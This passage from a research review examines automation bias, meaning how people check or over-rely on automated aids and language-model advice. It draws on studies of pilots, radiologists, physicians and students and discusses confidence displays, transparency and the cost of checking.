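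Researchers still dispute how general the first-failure effect is, and these results do not support the version in which each correct answer makes people a little less careful. If that version were right, more students should have followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. Fewer did so, though the difference was not significant. Two hours is a short time, however, so these results are weak evidence about an operator who has seen an aid work for two years. Studying the effect also takes many participants, because each has only one first failure and so supplies a single yes-or-no result.

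Among the students who worked with the aid for two hours, one early failure increased checking for the rest of the session. Those who had seen it opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust ratings fell sharply after the failure and then slowly recovered, but their checking did not decline as trust returned.

### Pilots, controllers and radiologists

Professional training does not prevent these errors. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) put experienced airline crews in a realistic flight simulator and gave them an engine emergency like the one in Skitka's scenario, in which the automated indications pointed to the wrong engine. Three-quarters of the crews with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. The study was small, so these percentages are rough.

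Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) similarly found that when a conflict-detection aid failed to report a conflict, air traffic controllers using it were less likely to notice the conflict than controllers working without it. Eye tracking showed that those who missed the conflict had looked less at the radar display, which suggests that they had not searched the traffic for themselves.

A study of mammography offers a different explanation for the same kind of error. Computer-aided detection programs mark areas on breast X-rays that might be cancer, and a specialist called a reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reports that one such program reduced errors by some readers on some cases but increased errors by others, although in theory the marks can only help because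 the reader still examines the whole image. The study found that when the program failed to mark a cancer, this could contribute to readers missing it, even if they said they distrusted the program.

One reason is that the absence of a mark is evidence that a shadow is harmless. In an invented example, 10% of faint shadows of a certain kind are cancers, and the program marks 90% of the cancers and 30% of the harmless shadows. If it leaves a shadow unmarked, the chance of cancer falls from 10% to about 1.6%. A clinic that recalls only patients whose risk is above 5% would recall all of these patients without the program, but only those with marked shadows when using it. A reader who examines every shadow and uses the program sensibly would then miss one in ten of the cancers, all of which the clinic would have caught without the program, but would avoid nearly two-thirds of the recalls.

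Alberdi and colleagues call this normative reliance, meaning reliance based on correct reasoning about what the absence of a mark implies. They think readers may make the adjustment unintentionally. A program that leads to more recalls of marked cases strains the clinic's capacity, so readers may start to require stronger signs of cancer before recalling an unmarked case. Readers may also go too far and miss cancers that the clinic had the capacity to catch.

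An aid can also interfere with checking even when readers do not rely on it. Every false mark takes time to dismiss, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. If a true mark appears among several that are obviously false, the reader may dismiss them all. When a case is very uncertain, readers who distrust the program may still base their decision on the absence of a mark if they have no better evidence.

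A clinic might require readers to record a provisional decision before they see the program's marks. That should help readers who search less because they are waiting for the program. It would do less for readers who have raised their standard for a recall, and the extra step could add to the time pressure that made some readers search too quickly.

### When a check is worth making

Alberdi and colleagues report that the psychologist Neville Moray objected to how researchers use the word "complacency", because he thought it blames operators for problems that often lie in the design of the automation. Someone with several displays cannot watch them all at once, and should look least often at the ones that rarely need attention. Even a person who divides their attention as well as possible will sometimes miss a failure, so a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. Wickens and Dixon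 similarly argue that busy people knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to save effort for other work.

Researchers usually judge whether people check advice enough by comparing them with an ideal operator, an approach Moray helped to develop. Checking less than the ideal is complacency, and checking more is excessive scepticism. Finding the ideal requires estimating the effort each check takes and the benefit it brings.

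Let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from following wrong advice and *c* the cost of the check. A check pays if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

In a hypothetical factory, a wrong repair stops production for an extra ten minutes, or 600 seconds, and checking a diagnosis delays the repair by ten seconds. If the aid is wrong 2% of the time and a check always reveals the error, each check saves an average of 12 seconds and adds a delay of ten.

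| Situation | Chance advice is wrong | Chance a check reveals it | Average saving | Cost of check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive operator | 2% | 100% | 12 s | 10 s | Yes |
| Operator who sometimes looks without seeing | 2% | 69% | 8 s | 10 s | No |
| Same operator, less reliable aid | 5% | 69% | 21 s | 10 s | Yes |
| Same operator and aid, at a busy time | 5% | 69% | 21 s | 30 s | No |

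The 69% is the highest success rate for complete checks that is consistent with Manzey and colleagues' first experiment. An inattentive check takes almost as long as an attentive one and reveals less, so it may be worse than no check. In the last row, the operator has other faults to deal with, and each check also delays work on those.

The same calculation makes it doubtful that the AutoCAMS students who skipped checks were complacent. The aid in the first experiment gave one wrong diagnosis in 19, and a wrong repair order wasted about a minute. Even a perfect check would have saved only about three seconds per fault on average, and opening two to four readings probably took longer. The researchers listed what a complete check requires, but that does not show that the check is worth the time. However, they had explicitly warned the students to check every diagnosis, and in a real spacecraft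 a minute without proper oxygen control could have consequences far more serious than lost time.

Operators' behavior in the 1993 cockpit experiment is harder to defend in this way. In the constant-reliability condition, one group's system handled about 88% of the faults and another group's handled about 56%. The two groups caught similarly small shares of the faults their systems missed, although a sensible operator would watch the less reliable system much more closely. People do adjust in other tasks. In Schuler's pooled data, for example, they checked alarms less often when a larger share of the alarms were true.

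The formula also leaves out the information about the aid that a check provides even when the advice is right. An operator who never checks cannot find out that the aid has become less reliable. Occasional checks can therefore be worthwhile even when the formula doesn't justify any single one, especially after a software update or a change in working conditions.

### Time pressure, accountability and a second person

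The way an aid presents a decision can create time pressure. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students with the most automated aid took 21 seconds to order the right repair, while students with either of the other two aids took about 28. All three aids gave the same diagnosis at the same moment, but one click on the most automated aid started the whole repair, so students could finish sooner by accepting quickly.

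Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the opposite with nearly the same task. Their most automated aid acted by itself unless the participant vetoed it within a fixed time, and people using it spent longer checking its diagnoses than people with a less automated aid did. Accepting a diagnosis quickly saved them no time, because the aid waited for the same interval anyway. Manzey and colleagues caution that strong practice effects and the difference in time pressure make this result hard to interpret. It still suggests a simple change that designers could test. A short compulsory wait would remove the reward for confirming a diagnosis unread, though it could do harm in an emergency that needs an immediate response.

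Making people answerable for their decisions should give them more reason to check for errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues tried to make professional pilots accountable in the same way, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Airline pilots already answer for the safety of their flights, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little. The pilots who felt accountable may also have been more careful in general, so the feeling may not be why they checked.

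Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error when Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs in the same flight simulation. The second member of each pair was also responsible for monitoring, but had multiplication problems to solve at the same time. The experiment shows that a busy partner is a poor safeguard, but it did not test whether a partner with no other task would catch more errors.

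In the same experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no difference, and neither did telling participants that they must check each one. Participants who also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed fewer wrong directives, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that, since even the best-informed group followed 43% of the wrong directives, but it also shows that explaining the errors can make one kind less common.

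## Confidence displays, explanations and training

Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no difference in Skitka's flight simulation, probably because it didn't help participants tell right directives from wrong ones. Explaining the two kinds of error to participants reduced commission errors, perhaps because it told them what to look for.

People miss many of an automated aid's errors even after a specific warning. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) told 193 participants that their aid could overlook a relevant factor or miscalculate its effect. Those with a 90% reliable aid still accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations. Everyone received a warning, so the experiment can't show how many they would have accepted without one.

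To judge whether a confidence display, explanation or training helps, researchers need to measure both how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. People have become better at telling good advice from bad if one rate rises and the other doesn't fall. But if they accept more of the right advice and reject less of the wrong advice, they may only be agreeing with the aid more often.

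Agreeing with an aid more often can improve people's accuracy even if they catch fewer of its errors. Suppose people accept 75% of right advice and reject 60% of wrong advice, and a new display raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to 45%. With an 80% reliable aid, their accuracy rises from 72% to 81%. With a 40% reliable aid, the same change lowers their accuracy from 66% to 63%.

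### Confidence in each piece of advice

A confidence display is a warning that varies from case to case, so it can help users decide which advice to check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested one in their icing experiment, in which each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches. Half of the 30 pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half, who saw continuous updates of the aid's confidence, had significantly fewer stalls, estimated its accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response didn't work.

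According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a common strategy among these pilots was to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. When there are only two options, rejecting advice without looking further helps only if the advice is wrong more than half the time.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found no benefit from confidence figures. Their 56 students steered a simulated ship to avoid another, with an aid that recommended which way to turn. Half also saw the aid's confidence as a percentage. The aid was wrong in eight of the 32 scenarios in which it recommended a turn. The last column of the table combines students with and without the confidence figures.

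| Difficulty | Recommended turns | Share that were right | Confidence displayed | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 100% | 75–80% | 81% |
| Moderate | 11 | 73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 12 | 58% | 65–69% | 64% |

Students shown the confidence figures followed 76% of the right recommendations and 61% of the wrong ones, compared with 75% and 51% for students who weren't shown them. Neither difference was significant, but each student received only eight wrong recommendations, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

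The aid's accuracy varied by 42 percentage points between easy and hard problems, but its displayed confidence varied by 15 at most, so the figures gave students little useful information. Even on hard problems, its advice was right more than half the time. Students also could not change their decisions, whereas McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could correct a mistake while the display was still updating. Any of these differences might explain why confidence information helped the pilots but not the students.

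The narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because Tatasciore and colleagues used a wider one and also found no overall benefit. Their 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, with an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, which matched the aid's accuracy.

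| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Students without labels | 88% | 73% |
| Students with labels, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| Students with labels, "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |
| Students with labels, "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |

The students noticed the labels, since they agreed more readily with advice labelled high-confidence and took longer over the rest. But the labels didn't improve their overall sensitivity (*d*′ was 1.98 with labels and 1.99 without).

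Users can be right to reject highly confident advice less often. By the usual signal detection formula, an ideal user with a *d*′ of 2 would reject only 46% of the wrong advice labeled highly confident, and 79% of the wrong advice with the other label. But using the labels perfectly would raise this user's accuracy only from 87.3% to 88.8%. A confidence display can therefore work as intended and still improve accuracy too little for most experiments to detect.

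Results for machine-learning advice are also mixed. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites a study in which displaying high uncertainty about a model's inputs reduced users' trust. In another study, confidence percentages had little effect on reliance when users also knew the model's overall accuracy.

### Explaining what the aid considers

Pharmer and colleagues had more success in their other experiment, in which they explained the aid's inputs beforehand. A ship that has to give way at sea should normally turn right and pass behind the other ship. In an earlier study, students had often rejected advice to turn left, apparently because it broke this rule. The new version of the aid took the rule into account along with safety and efficiency, and the researchers told students this in the instructions.

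The 72 students in this experiment accepted 61% of the correct advice to turn left, compared with 48% in the earlier study. They also accepted fewer of the aid's wrong recommendations (68% compared with 85%). Together, these changes suggest that students were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. They may have accepted more of the correct left turns because they knew that the aid had considered the rule, which they could not have learned from a confidence percentage, and so no longer had to assume that a left turn was an oversight.

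The evidence is weak, however, because the experiment had no control group. The aid's algorithm changed along with the instructions, so either could have caused the improvement. The students still followed wrong recommendations 68% of the time, compared with 72% for right ones. Pharmer and colleagues first report that ships passed at safer distances than in the earlier study, but later conclude that safety did not improve.

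### Telling people how often alarms are right

Schuler studied overall statistics about an aid's alarms and silences. These statistics can help people decide whether to spend their time checking alarms or silences, but they cannot identify a particular false alarm.

Schuler first reanalysed an experiment by Du and colleagues (2020), in which 60 students used the drone simulation with threat photographs. One group knew the aid's overall reliability. Another knew the shares of threats it detected and of safe scenes it correctly passed over. The third knew its positive and negative predictive values, which are how often its alarms and its silences were right. The table gives results from the second half of the trials with a 74% reliable aid, for which these values were 54% and 92%.

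| Information given | Followed alarms without checking | Relied on silences without checking | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 30% | 49% | 265 |
| Detection rates | 31% | 36% | 256 |
| Predictive values | 17% | 85% | 278 |

Students who knew the predictive values mostly trusted the aid when it gave no alarm and were wary when it gave one, which was appropriate for this aid. Detection rates are harder to use because they don't show how likely an alarm is to be true.

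Schuler then tested 78 students with an aid that was right 67% of the time when it raised an alarm and 75% of the time when it didn't. One group saw these predictive values as percentages, another saw them as frequencies, and a third received no information. In the last quarter of the experiment, the two informed groups averaged 280 and 284 points and the uninformed group averaged 276, but the difference was not significant.

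The informed students seemed to settle into a strategy sooner. By the third quarter they relied on 50% to 57% of silences without checking, compared with 35% in the uninformed group, though the overall difference in reliance was not significant. The uninformed group came from Schuler's previous experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. This aid's alarms and silences were about equally trustworthy, so there was less to gain from knowing the figures, and the uninformed students could learn much the same thing from the feedback after every trial.

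### Showing the aid's reasoning

Designers can also show people how the aid reached its recommendation, which is called transparency. A research group including Loft and Tatasciore has repeatedly tested transparency with the uncrewed-vehicle task. In this task, the better vehicle depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. These factors matter to different degrees on each mission, and conditions such as rain can change them.

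The basic display in the 2024 experiment showed only how much weight the aid gave to each of the three. The more transparent display added bar charts of the scores the aid had calculated, with a symbol for each condition it had taken into account. If the map shows that rain will delay one vehicle by ten minutes but the chart has no rain symbol, the user can see that the aid overlooked the rain and work out whether the delay makes the other vehicle the better choice.

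In that experiment, the charts raised acceptance of correct advice from 86% to 91%. Rejection of wrong advice stayed about the same (72% and 73%), although the charts contained the evidence students needed to find the aid's errors. Sensitivity, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, rose from a *d*′ of 1.81 to 2.15, entirely because students accepted more correct advice. Correct decisions took 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7, and students rated their workload slightly lower, at 4.2 instead of 4.5 out of 10.

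Gegoff and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023, when they compared charts of the final scores with charts that also showed how the aid had calculated them. The added detail raised the success rate on right advice from 88% to 94%, cut the time for correct decisions from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds, and lowered participants' workload ratings from 58 to 53 out of 100. It did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice. The improvement on right advice was largest with a 65% reliable aid, whose right advice participants otherwise handled less well. But participants succeeded only if they also judged correctly whether the aid's information was accurate, so part of the gain may reflect better judgements of the information rather than better choices of vehicle.

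People may use the charts to compare the vehicles quickly and seldom check the charts against the map. That would explain why they decide faster and accept more good advice without finding more errors. Neither experiment recorded where people looked, so this is a guess.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students do the task both with and without recommendations, to separate the effect of the charts from that of the recommendations. Each student had either no charts, simple ones or detailed ones. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time and raised average accuracy from 85% to 89%. People and aid together therefore did better than either alone, unlike in many of the experiments on combining advice with one's own judgement.

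The charts significantly improved accuracy when students also had a recommendation, but not when they chose without one. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the charts help only alongside a recommendation, but their data don't establish this because the difference between the two effects was not significant (*p* = .28).

Correct decisions also took longer with charts, at 19.9 seconds with simple charts and 15.7 with detailed ones, compared with 14.2 without charts. The time saving in the 2023 experiment was likewise relative to simpler charts, so designers should not expect the same saving over a display with no charts.

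People might examine an aid's reasoning more carefully if they had asked to see it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 73 students and an 80% reliable aid. When students could choose, they requested the detailed display on only 39% of missions, and 12 never did. They requested it more often on missions they considered difficult, but not on those where a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice did not improve their discrimination, and it increased their workload.

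This time, even the fixed detailed display did not improve discrimination. It raised acceptance of right advice from 88% to 92%, but mainly by making students more inclined to agree. A second experiment with 88 students also found no gain in accuracy, although decisions were faster. When the researchers pooled their experiments on this task, however, greater transparency improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload. Some experiments elsewhere have found better discrimination. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, describes a study in which people became better both at accepting right proposals and at rejecting wrong ones.

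### Explanations and forced deliberation

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice, for instance by having them answer first. This reduced overreliance but required more effort. Reducing overreliance is a clear improvement only if people don't also reject more good advice.

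Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether people use advice better when they can see its parts. Each of 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The model assessed each car three times, once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate verdicts. Half of each group received written explanations.

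The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the advice was right.

| Separate verdicts | Shown to participants? | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | No | 71% | 38% |
| Agree | Yes | 80% | 25% |
| Disagree | No | 69% | 46% |
| Disagree | Yes | 69% | 47% |

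Participants treated agreement as confirmation, which made them accept more advice, both right and wrong. Visible disagreement did not make them more suspicious. The written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 70% to 75%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 40% to 38%, a change easily explained by chance. This looks slightly better than a general increase in accepting advice, but the data were not sufficient to distinguish the two.

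Participants who had both the separate verdicts and the explanations were right 67% of the time, compared with 62% for those who had neither. Most of that gain came from agreeing more often with an aid that was usually right. Participants would have scored 75% by always copying it. The same changes in acceptance and rejection would lower accuracy with an aid that was right less than about 47% of the time.

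It is usually sensible to be more confident when two sources agree, and participants received no feedback that could have taught them that agreement didn't indicate correct advice here. But both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. The figures for wrong advice also depend on only 16 cars, eight with agreement and eight without.

The vehicle charts were easier to check than the car explanations. Students who doubted a chart could compare it with exact figures on the map, but people who read that a car's condition justified its price had no comparable standard. Mishra and colleagues similarly argue that information about how a system reached its answer is not evidence about the case itself. Being able to check an explanation is not enough, however, since the students with the charts caught no more errors.

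Forcing people to spend time on a decision is not enough either. Every participant in the car experiment had to view each listing for at least 20 seconds, and they still rejected about twice as many pieces of right advice as wrong advice. Right advice was three times as common, so they were somewhat more likely to reject a given piece of advice if it was wrong. No group went without the delay, so its effect is unknown.

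### Practice with right and wrong advice

People may need practice before they can use an explanation well. In the first experiment on self-selected transparency, the detailed display significantly improved acceptance of right advice among students in their second block of missions, but not among those in their first. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that students need consistent practice to develop strategies for using the charts, and that mixing detailed and basic displays in the same block may have made this harder. However, this comparison was between different students, and it showed no improvement in catching errors.

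Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that practice has to cover every kind of error that matters. It also has to include enough correct advice, because a trainee who practises only on the aid's mistakes could get every exercise right by rejecting everything, much as some of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots rejected all low-confidence advice. A better exercise would mix correct and incorrect recommendations that look equally plausible, have the trainee check each one against the raw data, and then reveal the answer. The trainer could score acceptance of correct advice separately from rejection of incorrect advice.

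## Advice from machine-learning systems and language models

A trainer who builds an exercise from right and wrong recommendations has to know which mistakes the aid will make at work. Even the developers may not know this if the aid is a trained model, a program that learned its task from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Most of the earlier experiments didn't have this problem because the researchers scripted the aid's errors.

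### What changes with a trained model

Controllers can learn when to expect errors from a conflict detector that fails in storms. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce more text, can fail for less visible reasons. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested language models on 100 medical cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. They also made ten versions of each case by changing details that specialists considered irrelevant to the right recommendations. Every model did worse on the changed versions. Doctors can't learn from experience which cases to check if the detail that causes the error has no medical significance.

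Trained models are also often better than the people they advise. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Even an ideal user would rarely overrule an aid that strong.

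Unlike a warning light, a language model can give reasons for its advice, and it can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that this fluency makes people accept more wrong advice, but found no study that tested this directly.

### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

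People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, people or the AI, by 0.23. This second result depended on which was stronger. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same design and equally accurate AI.

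| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but people who are better than the AI also have an easier baseline to beat. They can improve on their own score by accepting a few good suggestions, while people who are worse than the AI have to accept nearly all of its right answers and still reject some wrong ones to beat its score.

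The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but the gain by itself was not.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were not generative, and they are now old. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore built a self-updating meta-analysis that covers only generative AI. Language-model agents find the papers, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 version contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

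| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The similarity is striking, but the second row for 2026 comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because few researchers also tested the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are probably weaker than current ones.

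Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answer. Experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the explanations caused the larger gain.

Newer trials with physicians have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians working with the AI showed no clear advantage over the AI alone in either case.

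### Physicians given deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included training in how to critically evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

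Physicians with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This difference is averaged over six cases, including three on which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the rest. Reading the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

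The trial had no group without advice, so some of the 28 points may reflect help that physicians didn't receive rather than harm from being misled. Physicians were still misled after taking the course, but without an untrained group, it is unclear whether the course helped.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was an average across three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

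The rating probably helped because, unlike a general warning, it gave physicians new evidence about the case, much like a second opinion. Its value in clinical practice would depend on whether the other models catch naturally occurring errors as well as they caught inserted ones.

### Advice that leaves something out

People can also go wrong by accepting advice that is correct but incomplete. In Wu and colleagues' tests, more than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. An incomplete plan may look complete, so readers have to think of the missing step themselves.

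In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four everyday events, such as a camping trip, and offered them advice from GPT-4. The researchers had secretly removed one key step from each piece of advice. Participants asked for advice on 81% of events, more often when they were confident in the AI and less often when they were confident in themselves.

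| | Took the advice | Declined it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a model plan's steps included | 55% | 27% |
| Plans that included the removed step | 15% | 30% |

People who took the advice wrote plans that were twice as complete but half as likely to include the missing step. Participants chose whether to take it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But it is hard to explain the result by saying that those who declined were more thorough, because their plans were much less complete. In a second study with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues assigned the advice at random. Seeing it raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves.

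Wu and colleagues had 101 US physicians each write management plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but they still scored below leading models working alone. Those who used the chat averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages and often left out appropriate steps that the model had suggested.

If the physicians had added every suggestion to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4. Their plans and the model's suggestions contained different ideas. Combining ideas is easier in a plan than in a diagnosis, because a plan can include both sets, while a diagnosis often requires choosing one answer.

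### How people gain from an aid that misleads them

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded physicians' answers before and after advice, which makes it possible to count gains and losses separately. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer with citations to medical sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published figures imply these counts:

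| Physician's first answer | Model's answer | Decisions | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 87 correct answers in 736 decisions. Wrong advice can account for at most 17 of those 23 changes, because in the other six the model had agreed with the physician's original right answer.

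Physicians switched to the model's answer in 64% of cases where only the model was right and kept their own in 65% of cases where only they were right. Their accuracy improved because cases where only the model was right were 3.6 times as common as cases where only the physician was. It would have improved even if they had given up all 48 correct answers that the model contradicted.

The net benefit of advice can grow simply because the aid improves, even if people get no better at catching its mistakes, so it is a poor measure of how well they resist errors. A net benefit also doesn't help the patient whose doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis.

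Physicians were much more likely to accept the model's answer, whether right or wrong, when they thought at least one citation supported it. When they saw support, they adopted 77% of the right answers they had missed, compared with 34% otherwise. However, they resisted only eight of 23 wrong answers when they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw none.

Using citations this way was mostly sensible, since the model was right on 93% of questions where most raters thought the citations supported the answer and on 66% of the others. However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

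### Mammography in the laboratory and in practice

Experiments that deliberately include wrong AI advice can make such advice look very harmful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms were. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

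| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Yet AI-supported reading has performed well in a real screening programme. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the full results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the rest found between screenings. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, specificity (the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

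These results are compatible with harm from wrong advice. Suppose each group had 1,000 cancers, so that screening found 805 with AI and 738 without. AI could have helped readers find 67 extra cancers without making them miss any, or it could have helped them find 100 extra and made them miss 33 that they would otherwise have found. No woman was in both groups, so the trial can't distinguish these possibilities or rule out that readers missed cancers the AI hadn't marked, the error that Alberdi and colleagues studied. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI. This difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that any misses outweighed the gains.

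The Swedish trial also tested more than advice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent scans with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support. Some of the benefit may come from assigning the second reader to the scans that most needed one. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong and counted any wrong rating as an error, even if it would not have led to a missed cancer. Their experiment measures how far a wrong suggestion can sway a reader's rating, rather than what a whole screening system achieves, as the trial does.

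### Several AI advisers at once

People can now ask several models the same question. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether this helps. In their main study, 260 people predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each answered 50 questions of one kind, first alone and then with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. The advisers were small prediction models, each 70% accurate, and GPT-4o wrote the reasons given for their predictions.

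Three advisers were better than one for income (74% compared with 71%) and dating (68% compared with 64%), but not significantly better for reoffending. Five advisers were no better than three.

Agreement among advisers strongly affected people's decisions. In the income task with three advisers, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46% when it split two to one. People whose first answer was right kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong and 60% when two were wrong.

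Some of what Tsuchiya and Baba call overreliance on consensus is justified. If three 70% accurate advisers made independent errors, a unanimous verdict would be right 93% of the time, but a two-to-one verdict would be right 70% of the time, no better than a single adviser. A three-to-two verdict from five such advisers would also be right 70% of the time, and people with five advisers did not significantly improve after seeing a three-to-two split.

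The advisers here had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped, making their unanimous advice less than 93% reliable. Commercial models' errors may also overlap if the models learn from similar text.

### Deciding whether to hand over a task

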